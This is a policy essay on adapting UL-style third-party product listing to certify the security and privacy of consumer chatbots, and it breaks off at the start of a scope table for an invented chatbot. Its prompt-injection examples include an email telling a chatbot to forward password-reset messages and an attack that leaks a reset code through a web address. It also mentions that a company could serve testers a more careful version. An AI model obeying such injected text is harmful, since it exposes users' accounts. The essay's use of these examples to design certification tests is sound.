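# Third-party safety listing as a model for certifying the security and privacy of consumer chatbots

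## How product listing works and what a chatbot is made of

In product listing, a manufacturer sends a sample of its product to an independent organisation, the certifier, which tests it against a published standard. If the sample passes, the certifier publishes an entry (the listing) naming the product and the standard it met, and the manufacturer may put the certifier's mark on its goods. The certifier continues to inspect the factory and can withdraw the mark. In the United States, the best-known mark is the letters UL in a circle, which appears on toasters, lamps and extension cords.

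Consumer chatbots, the products people use to talk to a language model, present buyers with a similar problem. Hardly anyone can judge whether a chatbot is secure or what happens to what they type into it. Whether listing could help depends on how much of the procedure relies on features that toasters have and chatbots lack.

### The insurers' laboratory

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with fire insurers. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer from MIT, was an inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, when he urged it to test electrical equipment before the public could buy it. The board turned him down. His opportunity came at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where miles of new wiring ran through buildings faced with jute and plaster. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), UL's authorised history, the fair's insurers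 considered refusing cover. They brought Merrill in to inspect the wiring and exhibits, and wrote the policies at least partly because of his inspections.

Insurers cared because they had to pay for a fire no matter who made the faulty switch, and they had little record of past losses from which to price the risk of new equipment. A test report could stand in for that record. After the fair, Merrill founded the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a Chicago fire patrol station, with backing from insurers and some electrical manufacturers. It started with $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. In 1895 the bureau completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. It incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901, and in 1906 it started a label service, which added assembly-line checks to the laboratory tests.

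The first official test, on 24 March 1894, was of an asbestos paper whose maker called it fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof but not that it was nonabsorbent. Asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it, but nobody had asked the laboratory to test whether it was safe to inhale. Every listing since has likewise covered only the hazards in its standard.

### One toaster, from standard to factory

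The American standard for toasters is UL 1026, which also covers slow cookers, pressure cookers and toaster ovens. One hazard it addresses is a heating element that fails to switch off. Intertek, a rival of UL, reproduces the relevant clauses in its *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018), which it sent to customers. An automatic toaster must have a backup control in case the normal shut-off fails. The backup must physically disconnect the power no more than 60 seconds after the longest normal toasting time.

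To find that time, the laboratory takes three toasters, sets each to maximum darkness plus any "frozen" or "defrost" extension, and fills them with commercially available white bread at about 25 grams a slice. It times one cycle on each and uses the longest time. A manufacturer can leave the backup out if the toaster runs for 30 minutes with every shut-off bypassed and ignites neither the food nor the test's indicator panel. Much of the test's value is that anyone with the same toaster, the same bread and a stopwatch should get about the same answer.

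The procedure around the test is mostly paperwork. UL Solutions, the company that now runs UL's testing business, describes it in its *Product Submittal Process FAQ*. The manufacturer asks for a quote, signs an agreement and sends samples with technical information, such as schematics and a list of materials (UL Solutions, *UL Certification Process*, 2023). Before testing starts, the manufacturer must also agree to later factory inspections. If the toaster fails, the manufacturer gets a letter describing the requirements it didn't meet, and can modify the design and pay for another test. If it passes, the engineer writes a report and a Follow-Up Services Procedure, which describes in detail how the tested toaster is built.

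UL's field representatives take that description to the factory and compare it with the products coming off the line. The description is important because the listing covers whatever matches it.

 A toaster with a cheaper thermostat is a different product, even if the box looks the same.

Sloan's *Third-Party Certification of Building Materials* gives the four criteria a product must meet to count as "listed" under American model building codes. The product must appear in a list published by an organisation that the code authority accepts; that organisation must be a third party; it must periodically inspect production; and the listing must state which standards the product meets. A laboratory test alone doesn't meet the inspection criterion, because testing three toasters doesn't show that the next hundred thousand will be made the same way. Sloan works for UL Solutions, which sells these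 inspections, but the reasoning is still sound.

Products can also lose their listing when a standard is revised. The backup control was a new requirement in 2016. In October 2018, Intertek gave its customers about two years' notice that it would withdraw existing listings on 24 November 2020 for products that did not meet the revised standard.

A listed toaster can still be unsafe. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 95,000 Proctor-Silex toasters that had the UL logo printed on the bottom. Their heating elements could stay on after the toast popped up, and there had been at least 24 complaints and three food fires.

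### Three things "tested" can mean

A shopper who hears that a product "has been tested" may imagine any of three quite different arrangements.

Medicines need a licence from the regulator before sale. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* prohibit anyone in the UK from selling, supplying or offering an unauthorised medicine, with some exceptions. An authorised medicine may be sold only on the terms of its authorisation.

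An air fryer in the UK needs no such permission. Under *The Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016*, the manufacturer of an ordinary mains model must design it to meet the safety objectives, prepare technical documents, and carry out the conformity assessment or have someone else do it. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the marking, and keeps the papers for ten years in case the authorities want to see them. No outside laboratory has to test the air fryer. This is self-declaration, and the model form includes the words "sole responsibility". It is backed by the prospect of enforcement afterwards.

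Third-party listing sits between these. An outside body, usually private, tests the product and keeps checking it. A manufacturer can often sell without that body's approval unless a building code, retailer or other gatekeeper requires it. The body is only partly independent. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in a presentation that third parties have no interest in the sale but do have a financial interest in the assessment.

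Carnahan and Phelps (2018) write in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, that self-declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can remove bad products from the market. A chatbot that suggests recipes might well qualify, but the case for self-declaration is much weaker for one that can open a user's email.

### Inside a chatbot

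A chatbot looks like a single product to the user, but it has several components, and the company can change most of them separately. Suppose a user has linked her chatbot to her email and asks it when her flight leaves.

The app sends her question to the company's servers, where software assembles a long piece of text. The text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model before the user's first message, which cover what tone to take, which subjects to avoid and which tools are available. The software may add notes from memory, a store of details from earlier conversations, such as that she lives in Leeds or has a bad back. It then adds the conversation so far and her question.

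All of this goes to the model, a neural network of billions of numbers that the company set by training. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. The model normally retains nothing between requests. If a chatbot seems to remember a user's bad back, the software has stored that fact and added it to the text sent to the model, so there is a record that someone has to protect.

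The answer to her question is in her inbox, so the model produces a request to search it. A connector runs the search and adds the results to the text. Connectors are links that let a chatbot read or act on outside data such as email, files or web pages. Some only fetch data, while others can send a message, edit a file or make a purchase.

Connectors also expose the chatbot to prompt injection, an attack in which the chatbot treats text it reads as an instruction. Anyone can send her an email telling the chatbot to forward her password-reset messages to a stranger. The company's instructions, her question and the stranger's email all reach the model as one stretch of text. Companies mark off the different parts and train their models to ignore commands in fetched material, but training only makes the model less likely to obey them and can't block them the way the switch in a toaster physically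 cuts the current.

Safety filters block or flag certain user requests and chatbot answers. They are often smaller models or sets of rules, separate from the main model. A company can loosen a filter without changing anything else, and a user might never notice.

After a chatbot answers a user, the conversation usually stays on the company's servers. The company's data practices determine how long it keeps the conversation, whether staff or contractors may read it, whether it trains later models on it, which other firms receive any of it, and what the delete button deletes. A tester can learn very little about these practices by talking to the chatbot. The evidence is in databases, contracts and staff permissions, and examining it is closer to what Carnahan and Phelps class as an audit, an assessment of records, than to testing an appliance.

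### Security and privacy

For the purpose of a listing, security means resistance to attempts to make the product disclose data or take actions without authorisation. It covers the model and its connectors, as well as accounts, passwords and servers. Privacy means that the company and its product collect, use, keep and share personal information only in ways that the standard allows and that the user has had a fair chance to understand and control.

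Security and privacy overlap, but either can fail without the other. A company that trains on conversations after users have opted out breaches their privacy, even if no attacker is involved. If a malicious web page gets a chatbot to delete a user's calendar, security has failed, even though no one has learned anything about the user. A thief who copies stored conversations breaches both security and privacy.

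A chatbot could meet these definitions of security and privacy and still give wrong medical advice, flatter a user into a bad decision or help with a crime. A mark covering only security and privacy would therefore resemble UL's Classification Mark in scope, even if it were called a listing. According to UL's overview of its marks, the Classification Mark can cover a single risk and comes with a statement of what UL examined, while the Listing Mark concerns a product's reasonably foreseeable risks.

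### Where the toaster stops being a guide

A certifier can buy a toaster anonymously in a shop and take it apart. A chatbot runs on the company's servers, so the certifier connects to it as any customer would and can inspect the components behind it only if the company grants access. The company could in principle recognise the tester's account and serve it a more careful version. One large advantage of this arrangement is that the company can repair every user's chatbot at once, whereas a toaster recall depends on owners checking their model numbers.

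Because a chatbot's output varies, testing it can take many more tries than testing a toaster. Three toasters are enough for the bread test because toasters of one design behave much alike. Suppose an attack on a chatbot works once in a hundred tries, each independent of the others. Three tries would miss it about 97% of the time, and a tester would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. With millions of users, such an attack is a serious vulnerability.

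Unlike ordinary kitchen appliances, chatbots also face attackers who look for weaknesses and can read a published standard as easily as manufacturers can. UL Standards & Engagement's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances* describes a rule that pressure cookers must withstand five times their maximum design pressure, which leaves a margin for unexpected conditions. Attacks don't vary along a single scale as pressure does, so a tester can't create a similar margin by testing at several times the expected level. A chatbot that resists every known attack may fall to a new one a week later, even if the product hasn't changed.

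A toaster stays as the factory made it, apart from wear, but a chatbot company can replace the model, rewrite the system prompt or add a connector overnight, even for people who signed up months earlier. According to *Engineering Progress*, the average UL test took a month in 1916. A chatbot could change several times in a month, and the finished report would then describe a version that nobody was using, unless the company had agreed to keep one version unchanged.

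## Giving companies a reason to seek a listing

A chatbot company that applied for a listing would have to pay outsiders to examine its servers and accept limits on changes to its product. Few would volunteer for that. Toaster makers tolerate factory inspections because other people, who have their own reasons to be careful, refuse toasters without a safety mark.

### How a voluntary mark became hard to avoid

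No general federal law in the United States requires a manufacturer to get a lamp or a toaster listed. Much of the pressure to do so comes from the *National Electrical Code*, a model code for wiring and fixed equipment that states and cities adopt as law. It requires many products, including light fittings, to be listed, and a local inspector decides whether the work is acceptable. An electrician who installs an unlisted ceiling light may have to take it down.

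The electrical rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, require employers to use only "approved" equipment. That usually means equipment that an OSHA-recognised laboratory has listed or certified. Custom-built machines that the manufacturer has tested itself are one exception, but a company that wants to sell ordinary equipment to offices and factories needs the listing or certification.

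Insurers, who gave Merrill his first work, can refuse cover or charge more for it. Retailers worry about recalls and lawsuits. When hoverboards began catching fire in late 2015, Amazon asked sellers to prove that theirs met safety standards. In February 2016 the CPSC wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers that it would regard boards as defective if they didn't meet UL 2272, a voluntary standard only weeks old. After electric bike batteries caused deadly fires, New York City passed Local Law 39. Since September 2023, shops there may not sell an e-bike unless an accredited laboratory has certified it to a UL standard or another that the city accepts.

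In all these cases, someone other than the manufacturer has to check for the mark, and the mark applies to a particular product. An electrician can't satisfy the inspector with a certificate that the lamp company is well run. Most current rules and promises about AI instead put the duty on the developer, and often require only a certificate about the developer.

### China's compulsory assessment

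China already makes companies assess chatbots before the public can use them. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company offering a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots.

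The technical requirements are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers training data, the model and the safeguards around the service. An appendix of assessment methods takes up more than half of its pages. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that has to file has good reason to follow it.

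In much of the assessment, the assessor asks the chatbot prepared questions. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that publishes guidance on the standard, gives figures for two of the question banks. One holds at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse. The assessor draws 300 of them, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95%. The other holds at least 500 legitimate questions, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of the 300 drawn from it. Without that second bank, a company could pass by making its chatbot decline anything sensitive. A test of prompt injection would need a similar check, because a chatbot could otherwise avoid malicious emails by ignoring all email, which would make it useless to its owner.

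A third question bank covers all 31 of the standard's risk categories. The 2024 version, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required this bank to hold at least 2,000 questions. The assessor drew at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable.

These tests are mainly for controlling what chatbots say. The 2024 version covers some risks that are familiar in other countries, such as bias, copyright infringement and the disclosure of personal information, and others that concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system and history. A chatbot could do well on all the tests and still forward a user's password-reset messages to a stranger. The pass rates wouldn't suit security either. A chatbot can wrongly answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass, but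 it would be dangerous to connect to an inbox if it obeyed the same share of malicious emails.

The administrative side is more useful as a model. The regulator publishes a list of services that have completed the filing, and in April 2024 it told companies to display the model's name and filing number in their apps. An app that only calls a listed model goes through a lighter registration, so a small company need not repeat the whole assessment. This is fairly close to a public listing with a mark. The main thing missing is an independent certifier. Under the 2024 version, a company could assess itself or hire someone else to do it, and the state then decided whether to accept the result.

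It is harder to judge how strictly officials apply these measures. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation with commentary from a research centre at Georgetown University, the editors doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, because of fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models. Even so, China shows that a government can make chatbot companies seek approval for each service if it is willing to keep unapproved services off the market.

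### Proposals in the British parliament

Britain has no such requirement. *Guardrails for growth*, which MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements. The third is a lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and the fifth is the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release".

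The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, currently tests models with the companies' cooperation. The committee admires its work but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anything will happen when its assessment differs from the company's.

Filling each of the two gaps would affect demand for a listing differently. A rule that companies produce evidence before release would move chatbots from the legal position of air fryers towards that of medicines, but companies might still write the evidence themselves. Independent verification would bring in an outside tester. A product listing would become valuable only if the law combined the two and applied them to the chatbot that people use. The committee is mostly concerned with "frontier" models, the most capable ones, and wants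 the law to require AI developers to prevent harm. A developer might meet that duty by having its model tested in a laboratory, without the memory, connectors and filters that it later adds to the app.

The committee also says that AI will be hard to test like an ordinary product because a frontier model can serve many purposes, while a conventional tool performs a specific task. UL's engineers can test a toaster by timing a slice of bread because the toaster's purpose is clear. A chatbot standard would have to specify functions, such as reading email, and define failure for each.

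It is also hard to decide who should carry the duty, because many companies build chatbots on models they buy from someone else. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, which are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. It recommends placing responsibility on those best able to prevent harm. For a hijacked chatbot, that could be the model's developer, which trained it to resist malicious text, or the business that gave it permission to send email. A law that put the whole duty on the business would lead companies to apply for listings for chatbots whose most important component, the model, they can't repair.

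Both committees can only make recommendations, and neither report sets a date from which companies would have to follow them. The government's earlier plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), covered the obstacles to a trustworthy market in outside assessment and ways to support one. Better assessors would help a listing scheme, but chatbot companies would still need a reason to hire them.

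### Auditors for American AI companies

American companies are about to hire many assessors. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. The companies monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

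The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies accepted some in December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments are voluntary, although President Trump called the accord morally binding.

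This will create work for auditors but very little demand for a chatbot listing. The auditor examines the company's controls over its models, and could find them in good order even if the consumer app has a badly designed email connector. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, covers how long a company keeps users' conversations or who may read them. The signatories also don't match the chatbot market. They include Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, but not Microsoft, whose Copilot is a consumer chatbot, or any of the small firms that build companion apps on other companies' models.

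Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that even as a scheme for auditing companies, the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise even if one's assessment was much less rigorous than the other's. Desai runs an audit firm that sells this kind of work and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is right. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope, or assess controls it had helped design, and the company could still announce that it had passed.

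Illinois has gone further by making audits a legal duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Their recurring deadline should support a more dependable market than the accord. But the duty also falls on the developer, and an annual audit is a poor way to find out whether a recent update weakened a filter.

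A listing scheme could still use these audits. An auditor who already has access to the company's records could collect much of the evidence on privacy during the same visit. The company might then object less to the cost of a listing, but it would still need a reason to want one.

In September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks grew out of an essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, which proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation, but the law requires most American brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. An AI testing body would have little hold over a reluctant company without a similar requirement. And if it tested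 only models, a company could add an unsafe connector after the model had passed.

### Paying for defective software in Europe

The European Union's new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. They still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including software used over the internet.

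Here the duty attaches to the product people use. The manufacturer of a component, such as a model inside someone else's chatbot, may also be liable. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and a manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce. That suits a chatbot better than older rules that focused on the day a product left the factory.

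However, the directive covers only some kinds of damage, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If a malicious web page gets a chatbot to delete a user's family photographs and she loses money as a result, she may have a claim. But if the chatbot sends the photographs to a stranger, the leak alone gives her no claim under the directive, which leaves breaches of privacy to other laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation. The directive therefore gives companies a stronger reason to seek a security listing than a privacy one.

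Even the security incentive is indirect. A voluntary listing would be evidence that the company had taken care, but it wouldn't be a defence, since a product can be defective however careful its manufacturer was. Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the report of a test it failed, so its lawyers might advise against commissioning the test. Liability is more likely to produce demand for listings through insurers, who would have to pay the claims and could ask for a listing before covering a chatbot.

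Some insurers have begun to do this. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines insurance with certification, has a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Desai reports that the company and the American accountants' professional body now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, an established type of audit of a company's security controls, and that the technical tests are repeated every quarter. The buyers are mostly businesses that want to reassure other businesses. Other insurers have chosen to exclude AI. Since January 2026, optional wording from Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has let them leave generative AI out of general liability cover. An insurer that excludes AI does not need to find out which chatbots are safe, so exclusions create no demand for certification.

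### Gatekeepers for chatbots

Consumers are unlikely to create the demand. *Market Development* (2024), from the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites ENERGY STAR as an encouraging example. About 1,700 manufacturers and 1,200 retailers support ENERGY STAR, the government's voluntary label for efficient appliances. The programme estimates that a typical household saves about $450 a year, which people can see on their electricity bills. Someone who picks a secure chatbot sees no benefit unless the insecure one would have been hijacked, and she may be paying nothing for either. Federal law also generally requires government agencies to buy products with the ENERGY STAR label or of similar efficiency, support that a chatbot label would lack at first.

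Public purchasing could do the same for chatbots. A school system or health service could refuse to buy unlisted ones, and employers could forbid staff to use them for work. These policies would reproduce the effect of OSHA's rule without a new statute. But AI companies often sell organisations a separate version with different data practices and settings, so a company could get that version listed and leave its free public app unchanged. To prevent this, buyers would have to require the consumer product to be listed too, and it is unclear why a hospital, for example, would do so.

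A more promising approach is to make access to users' email depend on a safety test. Under Google's rules for developers, an outside app that reads Gmail messages and handles them on its own servers must generally pass a security assessment by an approved third party every year. This requirement applies to the app itself, including a chatbot with a Gmail connector, so good general management doesn't exempt the company. If Google and other email providers added a prompt-injection test to such assessments, many chatbot companies would have to take it within a year, because a chatbot that can't open anyone's inbox is much less useful. The existing assessment follows a general checklist for web application security, so someone would still have to write most of the new test.

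App stores could act as retailers in much the same way, but they can't reach people who use a chatbot through a web browser. The largest stores and email services also belong to companies with their own AI products. Google could require rivals' connectors to pass an expensive test while exempting its own chatbot, Gemini, which has internal access to Gmail. UL didn't have this conflict of interest because it never sold the kinds of products it tested. For such a requirement to be fair, the owner of the store or email service would have to put its own chatbot through the same test and let an outside certifier decide who passes.

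Legislators could also reward companies for getting listed. The NTIA suggests that certification might be the basis for a liability safe harbour, a rule that protects certified companies from some lawsuits. This would give companies a strong reason to apply, but victims of an attack that the test had missed would lose their claim. Legislators could avoid this with a narrower rule, under which a current listing would count in the company's favour without deciding the case, though this would weaken the incentive.

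### The case against compulsion

The first objection to a compulsory listing is usually cost. A machine can run an attack 300 times cheaply, but skilled people have to invent the attacks, examine the company's records, and return when the product changes. Desai warns that if assessment becomes too expensive for smaller developers, it will leave gaps across the market. A large company can spread the bill over hundreds of millions of users, but a start-up with ten thousand users can't, even if its privacy policy is better.

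Large companies also tend to write the standards. The six signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, and no small developer signed. A requirement that looks reasonable to them, such as a permanent team of attack testers, might keep out competitors without making chatbots much safer.

Both points have decent replies. The law could exempt chatbots that have few users and no connectors, where a failure does less harm, and let small companies rely on a test that the model's developer has already paid for, as China's lighter registration does. A certifier could publish its test methods and charge according to revenue. Even with these measures, a two-person company that wants its chatbot to read strangers' email would face a serious bill. That is probably appropriate, since a hijacked inbox is just as bad for the user when the company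 is small.

The objection that standards are premature is harder to answer. No test for prompt injection is as settled as the bread test, and once the law names a standard, companies will train their products to pass it. Changing the standard may take years. Supporters of compulsion can cite UL 2272, which the CPSC began to enforce when it was only weeks old, but engineers already knew a great deal about why batteries burn, and they didn't have to deal with attackers looking for ways around the standard.

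The NTIA's other example, the LEED certificate for green buildings, began as a voluntary scheme. The Policing Project at New York University's law school told the agency that LEED had since given lawmakers an objective standard to which they could tie building regulations. A chatbot listing could likewise start as a voluntary scheme and become a legal requirement only after people had seen it work. The NTIA accepts that new certification schemes struggle to gain legitimacy, and a scheme that hardly any company has joined will struggle most. Legislators would want to know whether listed chatbots suffer fewer breaches than unlisted ones, and nobody can tell them until a fair number of companies have applied. An email provider can require a test for connectors now, without waiting for that evidence, and replace the test when attackers find a way round it.

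## Defining what is listed

An email provider that wanted chatbots tested before they could open anyone's inbox would have to decide what each test result applied to. A model number and a description of its construction are enough to identify a toaster, but a name isn't enough to identify a chatbot, because it can stay the same through any number of updates.

A certifier could list the language model, the company's system for managing its AI work, or the whole product as it stood on a particular date. The certificate will probably look much the same to a shopper whichever it picks.

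### Listing the model

The model is the easiest part of a chatbot to identify. A certifier can compute a fingerprint of the model's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Testers can give the model thousands of malicious emails in a simulated inbox and count how often it follows the instructions in them. They can also check whether it repeats personal details from its training data. If fifty small companies build chatbots on the same model, all of them can use the same test report.

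The certifier could then claim that this model, with these settings and this system prompt, resisted a given percentage of a specified set of attacks. That claim doesn't cover the company's data practices, which account for most of a chatbot's privacy. The result is also a poor predictor of the finished product's security. A model that is easy to trick may do little harm in an app with no connectors, but even a much more resistant model can be dangerous if the company lets it delete files without asking.

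UL has long used its Recognized Component Mark for parts, such as switches and power supplies, that a manufacturer will build into a larger product. The report on the part sets conditions for its use, and the finished appliance still needs its own assessment. A report on a model could likewise set conditions, such as requiring a particular filter or limiting which connectors the company building the chatbot may add. The chatbot would still need its own assessment to earn a mark.

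### Listing the company's management

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to organisations. It sets requirements for the policies, roles and processes they use to develop and manage AI, as UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* explains. An auditor checks that the company has made someone responsible for AI risks, and that it assesses the effects of its systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Suprema, which makes biometric access systems, obtained a certificate in July 2026, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Suprema Achieves ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes as validating the company's governance of AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced its own certificate in January 2025.

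Such a certificate is evidence that the company had a working system for managing AI when the auditor visited, at least in the part of the business audited, but not of how well a particular chatbot resists attack. A company could find that malicious emails sometimes hijack its chatbot, decide to accept the risk, record the decision properly and keep its certificate. For this reason ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids them to let a client put the certification mark on a product or its packaging. A badge on a chatbot's login page would give much the same impression as a mark on a product.

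Good management still matters more for a chatbot than for a toaster. If a company doesn't record who changed the system prompt and when, a certifier can't tell whether today's chatbot is the one it tested. A listing scheme should therefore require evidence of good management, such as these change records, to support a product listing.

### Listing the whole product

The best reason to test the whole product is that features that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Suppose a chatbot has an email connector that can read messages but not send them, and a search tool that can open web pages but not see the inbox. Both might pass separate tests. Then an attacker sends the user an email with instructions for the chatbot to find the latest password-reset code and open a page on the attacker's website whose address ends in that code. The chatbot reads the email, finds the code and opens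 the page. The attacker's server logs every address visitors request, so the attacker now has the code, even though the chatbot hasn't sent an email.

Listing the whole product lets the certifier claim that a particular version, with particular features switched on, met the standard on a particular date. Most people would take a safety mark to mean something close to that. The listing doesn't cover later versions or features that nobody assessed. It also costs more than a test of the model alone and goes out of date faster, so the rules for updates matter nearly as much as the test.

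### UL 3115

UL Solutions published UL 3115, its requirements for certifying AI products, on 31 October 2025 and launched the certification service three days later. According to UL Solutions (2025), the assessments cover robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. UL 3115 applies to many kinds of AI products, in addition to any safety standard a product already has to meet. It also covers governance, such as how the company collects data, documents its work and keeps people in control, but the assessor applies these principles to a specific product and its intended use.

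UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", which UL Solutions uses for technologies with no established UL standard. UL's *Product Glossary* explains that the company owns these outlines and that they are not consensus documents. UL Solutions wrote the requirements in UL 3115 and also sells the certificates. For full UL standards, a technical committee at UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), UL's nonprofit standards body, must review and approve proposals for new standards (ULSE, 2026).

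There is a good argument for starting with an outline. UL 2272, which the CPSC used against dangerous hoverboards, also began as one. Robert Slone, UL Solutions' chief scientist, points out in the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that it can update an outline quickly, which is useful when attackers find a new method. The drawback is that consumer groups, rival laboratories and independent security researchers have no vote on what the outline requires.

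The contract, UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), defines the product as a piece of software or another digital product. The certificate doesn't extend to a separate product that incorporates it, so a chatbot built on a certified model would not itself be certified. Certificates last three years, with yearly surveillance, and the customer must notify UL Solutions whenever it changes the product. If no criteria exist for a product, UL Solutions may write some. This would be awkward for chatbots, because buyers couldn't compare two of them unless both were assessed against the same criteria.

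UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026. One was for an energy management system for data centres from Qcells, a clean-energy company. The other was for Omniconn Platform 4.0, which monitors and controls equipment in large buildings, such as cooling systems and fire panels. Both products rely on trained operators. Qcells' software plans energy use, and an operator reviews and approves the plans before they affect physical equipment. Operators of the Omniconn platform can approve, modify or decline its recommendations. Human approval is a reasonable safeguard in a control room, but a much weaker one when a consumer approves a chatbot's emails while distracted.

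It is not entirely clear how much testing these certificates are based on. In the May 2026 interview, Slone said that UL Solutions was then delivering the service "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. Customers submit documents showing how they built their systems. But UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* also lists product demonstrations, stress tests and customer-run tests. For Omniconn, UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations* mentions "targeted technical examination". These accounts may be compatible if the customers ran the tests and UL Solutions watched them or read the results. None of the accounts describes UL Solutions' own staff trying to break into a product, which is the kind of test that a chatbot with access to an inbox most needs.

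According to Slone, a certificate means that a product met defined requirements at one point in time, for a specific version and use, not that it is free of risk. A chatbot listing should adopt that definition, though "use" would take some work to define, since people use the same chatbot for tasks as different as planning a holiday and sorting out a divorce.

UL 3115 may be on its way to becoming a full standard. According to the CPSC's *UL 3115* (2026), a notice in the regulator's public calendar, ULSE scheduled a technical committee's kickoff meeting for 9 June 2026 and asked CPSC staff to take part. UL Solutions (2026) still called UL 3115 an outline in the notice for a webinar on 30 September.

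No consumer chatbot appears to have a UL 3115 certificate. UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026), from July, promotes the service but names no certified chatbot. In May, the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL's nonprofit research arm, arranged a discussion with CPSC staff about a new project on testing chatbots, according to the CPSC's *UL Research Institutes Digital Safety Research Institute Discussion* (2026). Another route may open for chatbots made for children. In October, the IEEE Standards Association's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026) promoted a certification for children's AI products that includes independent testing.

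### The target of evaluation

Governments that buy secure software have dealt with the problem of scope for decades. Many use the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer writes a document called the security target, which defines exactly what the laboratory will examine, known as the "target of evaluation". The definition covers the product, its version, the parts included and how to install them. The document also lists the threats the product should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions the developer claims. The laboratory then evaluates those claims for the product as defined, so the evaluation doesn't cover a product that the buyer installs differently.

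The target of an evaluation can be much smaller than the product sold, and the evaluation's assumptions can narrow the claim further. In October 2002 Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000. The evaluation used a US government template, the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumed that users were not hostile and aimed to stop casual or accidental breaches. It also assumed that any other computers Windows communicated with were under the same management, which was true of hardly any computer on the internet. The certificate was accurate and anyone could look up the assumptions, but a buyer who heard only that Windows had passed a security evaluation would have thought the certificate covered more than it did.

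Templates of this kind, called protection profiles, have a large advantage. A profile sets the requirements for a whole class of product, so a developer who claims to meet it can't quietly leave out the hard ones. A chatbot scheme would need its own profile, with assumptions that fit an ordinary user who can get email from strangers.

### A scope statement for an invented chatbot

Suppose a small company, Fellgate, offers a chatbot called Tansy, built on a model it rents from a larger developer. Tansy can search the web, remember details about the user and work with email. The scope statement in its listing might read as follows.

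| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Tansy for personal accounts, free and paid plans, on iPhone, Android and the web |
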